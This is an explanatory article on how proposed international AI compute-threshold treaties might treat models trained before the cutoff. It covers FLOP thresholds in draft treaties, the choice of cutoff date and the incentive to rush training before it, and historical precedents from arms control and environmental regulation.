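# Grandfathering frontier AI models trained before a treaty threshold takes effect

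## Compute thresholds, existing models and the state of treaty talks

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted several international treaties that would ban or license the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models above a set amount of computation, to stop companies and governments from building systems that people could not control. Developers have already trained models above most of the proposed limits, so a treaty would have to give those models some legal status. Grandfathering means treating what existed before a rule more leniently than what comes after, as when a new building code exempts old houses. In an AI treaty, it would settle which states keep their strongest models, and what they may do with them, once every state has agreed to make no more. Only drafts exist so far, and most of their writers gave grandfathering little or no attention.

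### From training run to finished model

A large AI model consists mostly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how the program turns an input into an output. In pre-training, a developer starts with random weights and has computers adjust them repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. This data includes enormous collections of text, code and images, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further, on examples of good answers or on tasks with a reward for success, to improve its skills or behaviour. Running the model, which engineers call inference, applies the existing weights to a new input without changing them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and post-train it, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

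A treaty needs a precise definition of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, defines it as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, which for most purposes means its weights. The definition covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not prompting, which gives better instructions to an unchanged model.

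The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations the computers carry out, in floating-point operations (FLOP). FLOP/s is the number of operations per second, and measures the speed of hardware. Training a conventional model takes roughly six FLOP for each weight multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion tokens of training data therefore takes about 10^26 FLOP.

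An inspector who cannot see the model can estimate its training compute from the hardware. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, a developer would need roughly 1,200 such chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, and about 12,000 to reach 10^26 in the same time.

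Drafters disagree on what compute to count. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines FLOP as 32-bit operations. Since developers now do most of their training in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, a developer could argue that almost none of a very large run counts. Scher and colleagues prevent this by counting the 16-bit equivalent or the raw total, whichever is higher. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that researchers also disagree on whether the total should include post-training and inference. A developer can adapt a future run to whatever convention the treaty adopts, but a finished model's compute is already fixed, so the convention determines whether that model exceeds the threshold.

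### Why the drafts count computation

The main argument for using computation as a trigger is that developers must plan the size of a training run in advance. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models by what they can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained. More computation has also tended to produce more capable models, a pattern researchers call scaling laws, so Scholefield and colleagues treat a computation threshold as a first filter for models that may carry high risk. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous abilities cannot catch failures nobody thought to test for. They give such tests a supporting role, helping to decide when to lower the threshold.

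Large runs also need hardware that is hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably identify data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, which draw about ten megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. At 1,000 chips, the coolers look like those of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000 figure comes from a single open study. A state that tried to conceal a site might be able to hide a much larger one. Still, a run of 10^26 FLOP over a hundred days needs roughly enough hardware for outsiders to have a fair chance of noticing it.

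A finished model is much harder to monitor than a training run. One copy runs on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, and the weights fit on ordinary storage. A treaty that relies on detecting large computing clusters in use can prevent the next big training run but do almost nothing to control models that already exist. Scher and colleagues concede something close to this when they argue for stopping early. They write that if a model could cause catastrophic harm merely by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training, and those controls would be more invasive.

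Computation is also an imperfect measure of a model's ability. Scaling laws describe patterns in past results that may not continue, and training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the transformer architecture behind today's language models brought a 7.2-fold saving by itself. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models each year.

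Most drafters respond by making the threshold adjustable. Miotti provides for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review it. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change it immediately in an emergency, but the governing council would have to agree to keep the change beyond thirty days. Each time regulators lower the threshold, models that developers trained lawfully under the old one will be above the new one, so a grandfathering clause written only for the treaty's first day will not be enough.

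Once a model exists, the argument from timing also no longer holds, because testers can examine the model itself. Compute can then only identify which models deserve closer examination. It is uncertain how much that examination would establish. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI Security Institute as saying that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

### Three treatments and three states

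Drafters have three basic options for existing models. Outright exemption lets states keep, use and change them as if the treaty did not exist. Licensing after the fact lets already trained models stay in use only if they pass a review. Use limits leave the models in place but restrict how anyone may train them further, run them, copy them or use them in AI research. A treaty can combine these options, for instance by licensing closed models and capping further training of open-weight ones, which no state can recall.

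Suppose a treaty bans training above 10^25 FLOP. (The European Union's AI Act already uses this number to mark general-purpose models with "systemic risk", though it imposes duties on the developer rather than a ban.) State A holds a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, fifty times the threshold. State B holds one trained with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the threshold. State C has none above it. The models held by A and B count as existing rather than new if they met the treaty's test of completion by its cutoff date.

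State A is the leading state because its developers hold the most capable model. States B and C lag behind but could catch up. Under an outright exemption, A and B keep their existing models, and C promises not to build anything like them. With no grandfathering, A and B must shelve or destroy their models, while C gives up only its plan to build one. The two lagging states therefore have different interests. An exemption preserves B's lead over C, but it also fixes in place a fivefold gap in training computation between A and B.

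### What the drafts provide for models already trained

Thresholds in the drafts range over several orders of magnitude. For four of the six proposals below, the table uses figures from a comparison that Koopmanschap and Barten published in July 2026. These four include the physicist Anthony Aguirre's 2025 proposal and *A Narrow Path* (2025), a later plan by Miotti and others. The figures for Miotti's original draft come from its own text. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which Scholefield and colleagues recommend, contains no figure.

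| Draft | Ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Models already trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^24 | 10^21 | Caught by a ban on possession and use |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Licence for modifications that raise capability |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^27 | 10^25 | Ceiling set above every model of its time |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | 10^25 | None | No rule among the mechanisms proposed |
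| Scher and colleagues (MIRI), 2025 | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 | Express rule |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty (Scholefield and colleagues), 2025 | None | For AI safety institutes to choose | No rule |

Only the MIRI draft expressly covers existing models. It lets them stay in use but forbids post-training them with more than 10^23 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, leaves all three of the draft's training thresholds unchanged.

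If a draft treaty has no rule for existing models, its effect on them depends on which activities it prohibits. A ban on training alone implicitly exempts any model whose training ended before the treaty took effect. Article II of Miotti's 2023 draft obliges states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the threshold, for civilian and military purposes alike, and no article makes an exception for older systems. Under that wording, State A would be in breach on the first day unless it got rid of its model. So would a private person with a copy of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model that took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train on the usual count. It is hard to tell whether Miotti intended this, because the draft has no timetable for disposal and no procedure for verifying it, both of which one would expect in a treaty meant to abolish models already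 in use.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is ambiguous about old models in a different way. Scholefield and colleagues call for audits of "models above the threshold", which could be read as requiring retroactive licensing of old models. But they place the tests during development, at intervals that public AI safety institutes approve, and the remedy for an unacceptable risk is to pause development, which can't be done for a finished model already in service. They did consider another kind of exemption, for an international research laboratory, and expressly rejected it.

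Koopmanschap and Barten list the threshold from Al Ramiah and colleagues as a hard ban at 10^25 FLOP. In the paper itself, that figure is an example of those that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the stricter reading probably reflects what the group had in mind. Either way, the mechanisms that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe act on chips and future training runs. The closest to covering existing models is model locking, in which chips encrypt the weights during training so that nobody can deploy the model elsewhere until an oversight body releases a key. Weights that developers produced on ordinary chips have no such lock. Al Ramiah and colleagues also accept that locking does not prevent misuse inside the laboratory that trained the model.

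Aguirre's cap applies to running models as well as training them, but he avoided the need for a rule on existing models by setting it above any model trained at the time. That works as long as frontier models stay below the cap.

In the example, the choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of how to treat existing models. State A's model used 500 times the computation allowed under a ban at 10^24, and State B's used 100 times. Under a ban at 10^27, both models would be legal, and State A could even train a successor with almost twice the computation. The only open question would be whether models above 10^25 need a licence if their developers trained them before licences existed. A high ceiling makes a treaty much easier for leading states to sign.

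Scher and colleagues reject that bargain because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think setting the threshold too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They set theirs slightly below the training compute of near-frontier open models as of August 2025, partly to allow for better algorithms. Accepting their reasoning therefore means accepting that many existing models will exceed the threshold.

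Some arms control treaties have set limits below what the parties already held. Scher and colleagues point to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which named the warships its parties had to scrap, and the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union each had to phase out more than four thousand nuclear warheads. Both treaties specified what would happen to existing weapons. Deleting an AI model is harder to verify than scrapping a warship, because inspectors cannot be sure that a state has deleted every copy.

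### Diplomacy in December 2026

Scholefield and colleagues think the treaty can work only if the United States and China both join. Scher and colleagues would make them the first two members of the governing council, each with a veto. The two governments are far from such an arrangement. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 but reached no binding agreement on AI. The two countries do have a dialogue on AI and plan to set up a channel to communicate about incidents.

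An incident channel would implement one of the milder articles in Miotti's 2023 draft, a hotline between national leaders on AI threats. It also fits the staged approach proposed by Scher and colleagues, which starts with transparency and confidence-building and limits training only later. Neither a dialogue nor a hotline restricts training, so neither needs a cutoff date, and the two governments can continue both for years without deciding how to treat existing models.

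The American position makes the later stages look remote. In *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", which would include a worldwide ban on training above a threshold.

The administration has nevertheless acted against finished models. In June 2026 it applied export controls to the Fable and Mythos models of Anthropic, an American AI company, which forced them out of public access. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the step unprecedented. The case is useful to treaty drafters because a government restricted models by name after their training, without first agreeing on a FLOP threshold.

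According to the same think tank, the administration also finished a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models in early August but has not published it. The framework covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of "today's most advanced models". If "today" means the current date, rather than the date the framework was written, an ageing model eventually drops out of the category, whereas a model above a FLOP threshold stays above it unless someone raises the threshold. American officials who took the same approach to treaty talks might well prefer to define existing models by ability, and negotiators would have to reconcile a clause based on computation with that preference.

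Campaigners are still pressing for a treaty. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. Scholefield and colleagues describe other researchers who consider binding agreements out of reach in the near term and would build on voluntary codes, technical standards and existing institutions. A voluntary code can leave the status of old models vague because nobody is legally in breach of it, but a treaty has to define their status clearly.

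Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and developers have kept training models since then. Each further year of preliminary talks adds to the number of models that a grandfathering clause would have to cover, and to the number of companies with a stake in a generous one.

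## Setting the cutoff date without starting a rush to train

A grandfathering clause needs a cutoff date, the day on which the list of existing models closes. If developers learn the date in advance, they can hurry to finish more models before it arrives, so a treaty meant to stop large training runs could cause a burst of them. An earlier date leaves less time for this, but it also excludes more models that developers trained lawfully.

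### Five candidate dates

Suppose talks on a ban above 10^25 FLOP open in January 2028. In July 2028 the governments announce that they intend to exempt existing models. They sign the treaty at the end of July 2029, it enters into force in January 2031, and a grace period ends a year later.

| Cutoff date | Time to hurry after the announcement | Who gains | Which runs miss the date |
|---|---|---|---|
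| Day before talks open | None | States with finished models, above all A | All runs in progress in January 2028, and all later ones |
| Announcement | None, except for insiders | A and B, and anyone who finished a model in the first months of talks | Runs in progress in July 2028 |
| Signature | 12 months | States with spare chips; C can train its first model above the threshold | Runs that start late or lack chips |
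| Entry into force | 30 months | The same states, with time for several runs each | Runs that start in the last few months |
| End of grace period | 42 months | Anyone able to train at all | Hardly any |

A cutoff on the day before talks open gives nobody time to react, unless a state saw the talks coming. The leading state may still gain an advantage by agreeing to talks only after its latest training run is complete. The main drawback is that the treaty would treat models finished in good faith during the negotiations as new, and longer negotiations would affect more models. In the example, this would apply to every model finished in the eighteen months before signing.

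Using the day of the announcement as the cutoff has much the same effect, though it also grandfathers models trained in the first months of talks. Only the officials preparing the announcement know the date in advance, but they may well tell their own country's developers.

If the cutoff is the date of signature, a developer has a year to train, enough for three 100-day runs. A state whose participation is indispensable can also delay signing until its model is ready. Using each state's own signing date would make this worse, because a state could join years late and have everything it had trained in the meantime grandfathered. A single calendar date for all states avoids that problem, although varying the date by state might make the treaty easier for lagging states to accept.

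Setting the cutoff at entry into force adds the time needed for ratification, which is hard to predict. The START treaty was signed in 1991 and entered into force at the end of 1994. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and closely resembles the MIRI draft, nevertheless uses entry into force as its dividing line. It classes any training of "an AI created before this Treaty entered into force" as post-training, with a cap of 10^23 FLOP. A state that discovers a larger run in progress must report and halt it, and the run may resume only if the treaty's agency approves. A developer halfway through a run of 10^26 FLOP would still need 5×10^25 FLOP, or 500 times the cap.

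Better algorithms make a long wait even worse. At the rate of progress that Scher and colleagues cite, a model finished just before the treaty enters into force could match one that would have needed about fifteen times as much computation at the announcement thirty months earlier.

A grace period lets nearly every training run in progress finish, which spares developers a loss and may bring in more signatures. But a 42-month grace period is also long enough to order chips, build a data centre and train a new model in it.

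### Why an announced date rewards haste

When no treaty is expected, a developer weighs the benefit of having a model sooner against the drawbacks of hurrying. Once governments announce that they will exempt models finished by a certain day, a developer that misses the deadline loses the model altogether. A model that meets the deadline also becomes more valuable, because the treaty stops competitors from building a rival. The more firmly developers believe the treaty will take effect, the stronger their reason to hurry.

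Suppose State A plans to train a successor to its best model with three times the computation, or 1.5×10^27 FLOP. On the hardware assumptions that Scher and colleagues use, the run takes 18 million chip-days on H100s. State A intends to start in January 2029 with 50,000 chips and finish 360 days later, in late December. If the cutoff is the signing in July 2029, the run will finish five months too late. With 100,000 chips, State A could finish in 180 days, at the start of July, and keep the model.

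The number of chip-hours is the same either way, so the extra cost comes from obtaining another 50,000 chips at short notice. If State A pays a dollar an hour above the usual rental price for them, hurrying costs an extra $216 million. Call this cost C. Let H be the value of having the model six months early if no treaty comes about, V the value of keeping the new model if one does, and p the probability that the treaty takes effect with this cutoff date. Hurrying pays when

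pV + (1 − p)H > C.

Suppose H is $100 million and V is $5 billion. State A would not spend $216 million to gain $100 million if no treaty were in prospect. If a treaty is possible, hurrying becomes worthwhile once p exceeds (216 − 100)/(5,000 − 100), or about 2.4 per cent. If V is only $1 billion, p must exceed about 13 per cent. The dollar amounts are invented, but whenever a model is worth many times the cost of hurrying, even a treaty that most people expect to fail can start a rush.

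A chip shortage weakens the incentive to rush. If other developers want the same 50,000 chips and the premium rises to $5 per chip-hour, hurrying costs $1.08 billion, which is worthwhile only if State A thinks the treaty is at least 20 per cent likely.

Scarcity constrains State C much less. It would need 1,200 chips for a hundred-day run of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $6 million at two dollars per chip-hour. If its engineers have the expertise, State C can train an exempt model slightly over the threshold before the cutoff for less than a hundredth of what State A spends on renting its chips. State B could use 20,000 chips to train a model as large as State A's present one in 300 days. Announcing a date therefore gives lagging states, as well as the leader, a reason to add to the list of existing models before the cutoff.

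### Rushes before other rules

Economists have measured this kind of behaviour most carefully among forest owners. The endangered red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. Federal guidelines from 1985 required a landowner with a colony to preserve 60 to 300 acres of forest for it, which cost roughly $30,000 to $200,000 in lost timber. Owners who cut their trees before any birds arrived had no such obligation.

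Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, studied 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina surveyed in 1984 and 1990. They measured an owner's risk of regulation by the number of woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of the plot, and controlled for the age, species and market value of the trees. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1 per cent chance of being harvested over the period if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9 per cent chance if there were many. Owners in areas with many woodpeckers also cut their trees 2.5 to 3.3 years younger than owners in areas with few. The results were statistically significant at 10 and 15 miles but not at 5. Zhang, in *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut.

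Lueck and Michael think it more plausible that a few owners changed their plans drastically than that every owner cut a little early. If a tenth of owners cut their trees at 40 years old instead of 70, the average cutting age would fall by three years. A rush to train would probably be just as uneven, since only a handful of developers have the chips for a very large run.

The comparison is imperfect because the woodpecker rule had no cutoff date. It applied to a plot whenever birds settled there, so owners were guarding against a risk rather than trying to beat a deadline. Two other episodes from North Carolina are closer to a rule with an announced date. In 1999, after state regulators proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands, landowners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual area within a few months, according to a newspaper report that Lueck and Michael cite. In 2006, federal officials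 told residents of Boiling Spring Lakes that they were mapping woodpecker habitat to protect, and Reason's *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006) describes owners felling mature pines in response. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy counted 368 cutting permits since February of that year. Neither episode has a comparison group, though the jump in wetland drainage is too large to be ordinary variation.

We can infer little about AI from the speed of these rushes, because trees can be felled in days with hired equipment, while training a large model takes months and tens of thousands of chips. But the motive is much the same, and it may be possible to weaken it in a similar way. A follow-up study, *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act* (Lueck and Michael 2004), found early cutting in the 1980s but little evidence of it in the 1990s. By then the government had halved the acreage an owner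 had to preserve. From 1995 it also promised owners who protected their existing woodpeckers that it would impose no further restrictions if more birds came. Lueck and Michael had expected such changes to reduce the incentive to cut early, although their data cannot prove that they did. Treaty negotiators could get a similar effect by placing strict limits on exempt models, which would lower V and give developers less reason to rush.

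Fossil fuels offer a case in which a limit became law years before it took effect. In 2008 the German economist Hans-Werner Sinn argued that owners of coal, oil and gas who expected climate policy would extract more before it arrived, an outcome he called the green paradox. Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) first tested this empirically in *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?* They used the American Acid Rain Program, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power stations that became law in November 1990 and took effect in January 1995. If Sinn was right, mines should have sold more coal between those dates, at lower prices, and the power stations that the limit would cover first should have burned more of it than others.

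Spot-market coal prices fell by about 9 per cent in 1990–1992 compared with the previous three years. But as a group, the power stations that the 1995 limit covered burned no more coal than comparable stations in the same states. Only stations that bought more than 40 per cent of their coal on the spot market increased their use, by roughly 14 to 17 per cent relative to the others. Stations bought most coal under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so the typical station could not take much advantage of the lower price.

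This example is more relevant to training than the woodpeckers are, because AI developers also depend on a scarce input that others have reserved. A company without its own chips may be unable to rent 50,000 within a few months at a reasonable price, while one that already runs a large cluster can move chips from serving customers to training. The rush would therefore favour the developers that are already ahead.

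Other evidence goes against Sinn. Bogmans, Pescatori and Prifti (2023) found that climate policies reduced investment by listed oil and gas companies by 6.5 per cent between 2015 and 2019, whereas the green paradox predicts an increase. Schneider's review, *Climate policy, resource owners' anticipations and the green paradox*, describes the findings as conflicting. They may be compatible, since an oil company that expects a shrinking market can pump more from old wells while drilling fewer new ones. Developers who expect a ban could likewise order fewer data centres while running their existing ones at full capacity. AI is the worse case because an exempt model stays useful for years after the cutoff, while oil can be burned only once.

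The clearest example of a rush before an arms control measure comes from nuclear testing. On August 22, 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Talks on a permanent ban would begin on October 31. All three countries carried out last-minute tests in September and October, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

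The American plan grew as the date approached. On August 29, Eisenhower approved a letter from McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, that set out a Nevada programme of nine detonations, six of them already planned, and up to seven safety tests. *Operation Hardtack II* (1997), a page on the Nuclear Weapon Archive website, lists 37 tests, more than twice the number in the letter. The laboratories fired 17 of them in the last nine days, including four on October 30. The United States conducted 77 tests in 1958, more than in its three previous record years combined, although the Archive attributes this partly to the general pace of the arms race.

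Most of the tests the laboratories rushed through were small. The 37 tests released 45.8 kilotons in total, compared with 35.6 megatons for the series they had just completed in the Pacific, and officials dropped a high-yield missile warhead test that the Pentagon had wanted. Several devices exploded with far less force than their designers expected. McCone could promise a quick series because the test site was ready and Eisenhower had already released enough nuclear material.

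A developer with its own chips is in a similar position, but ten weeks is too short for a new hundred-day run. With so little notice, developers could speed up large runs already in progress and start small ones. A cluster of 12,000 H100s needs only ten days to reach 10^25 FLOP. If 1958 is any guide, a short window before an AI treaty would produce a number of hastily made models just above the threshold, and perhaps one or two very large ones that were nearly finished anyway.

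### Standstills and the duties of signatories

States can close the window with a standstill, a promise not to start new training above the threshold while they negotiate or ratify the treaty. The standstill has to take effect as soon as it is announced. The halt that began on October 31, 1958 was also a voluntary standstill with no treaty behind it, and the ten weeks' notice made the rush before it possible.

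That halt lasted almost three years, without inspections. The negotiators never settled how to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. In the early 1960s American officials usually spoke of twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory, while the Soviets would accept about three. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev ended the moratorium on August 31, 1961, and the Soviet Union resumed testing the next day with a series that the Nuclear Weapon Archive calls the largest in history. The United States answered with underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring. Together the two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

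Soviet engineers must have prepared for months to begin such a series overnight, and the moratorium did not forbid them to. A standstill on training would have the same gap. Developers could keep buying chips, collecting data and improving their methods. If the standstill collapsed, they would resume training from a stronger position, and the side that had expected the collapse would be ahead. Inspectors could find a large cluster more easily than a small underground explosion, but they would also have to determine whether the cluster was training a new model or running an old one.

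A standstill also does not restrain states that have not joined it. France exploded its first atomic bomb in 1960, during the moratorium.

International law contains a weaker standstill that applies automatically. Under Article 18 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must not commit acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, provided entry into force is not unduly delayed. The United States has signed but not ratified the Vienna Convention, but it accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the convention.

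Article 18 would leave much of the period before an AI treaty takes effect uncovered. It does not apply before signature, and developers in the example have a full year before then to rush their training. After signature, a government can end the duty by announcing that it will not ratify, as the United States did in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court. It is also unclear which acts would defeat the purpose of a training ban. If the text exempts every model that exists on the day of entry into force, State A can argue that the negotiators foresaw further training before that day and chose to allow it. Others could reply that a treaty to prevent dangerous models has no purpose left if its signatories build them first, but no court has ruled on anything similar.

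Negotiators can avoid the argument by setting the cutoff no later than the date of signature. They can also agree to apply the training ban provisionally from signature, which Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits. This gives them a binding rule instead of a disputed principle, although some governments cannot accept provisional obligations without consulting their parliaments.

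### A backdated cutoff: the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The surest way to prevent a rush is to set a cutoff date that has already passed when developers hear of it, because nobody can hurry to meet it. The best-known example is Article IX.3 of the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which reserves the status of nuclear-weapon state for countries that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before January 1, 1967 (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance*). All other members may not have nuclear weapons.

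The Soviet negotiator Timerbaev (1999) writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* that the United States and the Soviet Union began confidential talks on the treaty in New York in the autumn of 1966. The two countries presented identical drafts in Geneva on August 24, 1967, and the treaty opened for signature on July 1, 1968 (Arms Control Association, *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)*). Other governments therefore saw the joint text almost eight months after the cutoff and could sign the treaty eighteen months after it. The treaty entered into force in 1970.

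The text gives no reason for the choice of day. The most likely explanation is that it limited the list to the five countries that had already tested: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. China, the fifth, first tested in October 1964, and the next country, India, first tested in May 1974. Any date between those tests would have admitted the same five, so January 1, 1967 probably mattered only because it was recent and already past. The cutoff rewarded France and China for ignoring earlier attempts at restraint. France had tested during the moratorium, and China had tested a year after the 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere.

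To be on the list, a country also had to have exploded a nuclear device. Israel secretly became able to build one around 1967, but it had not openly exploded one and could not claim a place. Other countries can detect and date an explosion, but not the end of a training run, so an AI treaty must also specify what a developer has to finish by the cutoff date and how to prove it.

It is hard to tell how much of a rush the backdating prevented. Had the cutoff been the day of entry into force, countries close to building a bomb would have had over three more years to test one and join the treaty with the same status as the five nuclear-weapon states. American intelligence warned in the mid-1960s that as many as 15 countries had reasons to want nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive in *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008). But those countries could not necessarily have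 built them in time. India, which was among the closest, did not test a nuclear device until 1974. Many more states and companies could cross an AI training threshold of 10^25 FLOP within three years, so backdating the cutoff would matter more for AI.

Backdating the cutoff for AI models would take more away from states than backdating did in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty's 1967 date forced no government to give up a tested weapon, because no new country tested one between the cutoff and the opening for signature, but AI developers finish large models every few months. If State B trained a model with 4×10^26 FLOP during the talks, a backdated treaty would require it to surrender the model or submit it to the rules for new ones, while State A kept an older model that was only slightly larger. State B might well refuse to sign. Backdating also won't deter developers from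 rushing to train if they expect a state with a valuable new model to bargain for a later date. The governments would have to announce on the first day of talks that no model finished afterwards will be exempt, and then refuse every request for an exception.

India objected to the division itself, called the treaty discriminatory and stayed out. Outlook India explains in *Inbuilt Bias* that the cutoff split the world into nuclear haves and have-nots, stopping new countries from acquiring weapons while allowing the five to add to their arsenals. Article III, in the text reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), also requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to conclude inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament. Timerbaev writes that without this promise, the other countries would have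 refused to renounce nuclear weapons.

American officials had seen that a permanent treaty would be hard to accept. In the summer of 1966 Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the US disarmament agency, suggested a treaty that would run for five or ten years, with a conference before it expired to decide whether to extend it. Fisher hoped to avoid the impression that countries were giving up nuclear weapons for ever, which worried West Germany in particular. A limited term would have let governments reopen the question of who belonged on the list.

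Instead, the date has stayed the same. India tested again in 1998 and later sought recognition as a nuclear power, but the members would have to amend the treaty to grant it. India, Israel and Pakistan can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, which would mean giving up their weapons. An AI treaty with a permanent cutoff could put State C in the same position if it stayed outside and later trained a model above the threshold. State C would then have to give up a working model to join, and each improvement to that model would make joining less attractive.

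## Deciding which models count as existing and checking the claim

Large models are trained in several stages, and negotiators could require a model to have finished any one of them by the cutoff date to count as complete. The choice matters for training runs in progress and for models that companies have not released, which are often the newest and strongest, but not for a model that the public has used for a year.

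### Four possible qualifying events

The treaty could require that by the cutoff date the developer had started the training run, finished pre-training, declared the weights to a treaty body, or released the model.

| Qualifying event | Half-finished run | Unreleased internal model | Base model without post-training | Merger of two older models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run started | Counts, and may continue | Counts | Counts | Unclear, because merging involves no run |
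| Pre-training finished | Does not count, unless the developer calls it finished | Counts | Counts | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Weights declared | The declared checkpoint counts, the rest of the run does not | Counts if declared | Counts as it stands | Counts only if the merged weights were declared |
| Model released | Does not count | Does not count | Counts only if released in that form | Counts only if released |

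On its original schedule, State A's planned successor will be about 58 per cent of the way through its 1.5×10^27 FLOP training run when governments sign at the end of July 2029. The latest saved copy of its weights, called a checkpoint, will already have taken about 8.8×10^26 FLOP to train, more than State A's best finished model took.

If starting a training run is enough for a model to count as existing, State A can continue to 1.5×10^27. This is the loosest test, since starting a run takes almost no compute. A developer could begin ten runs on the last day before the threshold takes effect and claim the right to finish them all.

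A requirement that pre-training be finished would be hard to enforce, because pre-training has no natural end. Developers stop when the budget runs out or improvement slows, so State A could declare the July checkpoint finished. The checkpoint would be somewhat weaker than a model planned for that length, because developers usually improve quality towards the end of a run by adjusting the model in smaller steps. But inspectors have no measurement that reliably separates a finished base model from an interrupted one. The research institute Epoch AI already includes Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth in its list of large models, at 5.2×10^25 FLOP, with a note that the model is still in training.

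A model's release date is the easiest to establish, because outsiders see the release. The European Union's AI Act uses a version of this date, giving a longer deadline to models that companies placed on the EU market before August 2, 2025. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model that a company had trained by that day but not yet marketed does not get the longer deadline. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, though, to include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

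A treaty that used release dates to decide which models count as existing would punish developers who hold a model back for safety testing and reward those who release early. It would also treat states unequally, because a military model may never have a release date.

Recognizing a base model as existing has little value unless the treaty also allows some post-training. Suppose State B finishes pre-training a model with 10^26 FLOP a week before the cutoff. The weights exist, and they count under every test except release, but the model is a poor product until State B trains it to follow instructions.

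Developers can merge models of the same design by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Suppose two models each took 6×10^24 FLOP to train. Both are below the threshold of 10^25 and need no exemption. The Commission counts the computation behind all the weights in a merger, so under its method the merged model has 1.2×10^25 FLOP and exceeds the threshold, although nobody has carried out a training run of that size. Scher and colleagues' definition of a training run probably does not include plain averaging, which optimises nothing. A treaty that bans only training runs would therefore not cover the merged model, but one that bans models would. If both original models were built from the same base model, the treaty should also say that the base model's computation counts only once.

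The most workable test is whether a model's weights were declared, because inspectors can examine a specific file and nobody has to judge whether training had finished. Under this test, State A could keep its July checkpoint but could not continue the training run past it.

### The battleship Mutsu

Negotiators at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 quarrelled over which ships counted as complete. On the opening day, November 12, 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the naval powers stop building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years and scrap nearly all those under construction. The remaining ships would leave the American, British and Japanese fleets in a ratio of roughly 5:5:3. Hughes named the ships to be scrapped, including Japan's Mutsu, which was described in the proposal as launched, meaning afloat but unfinished.

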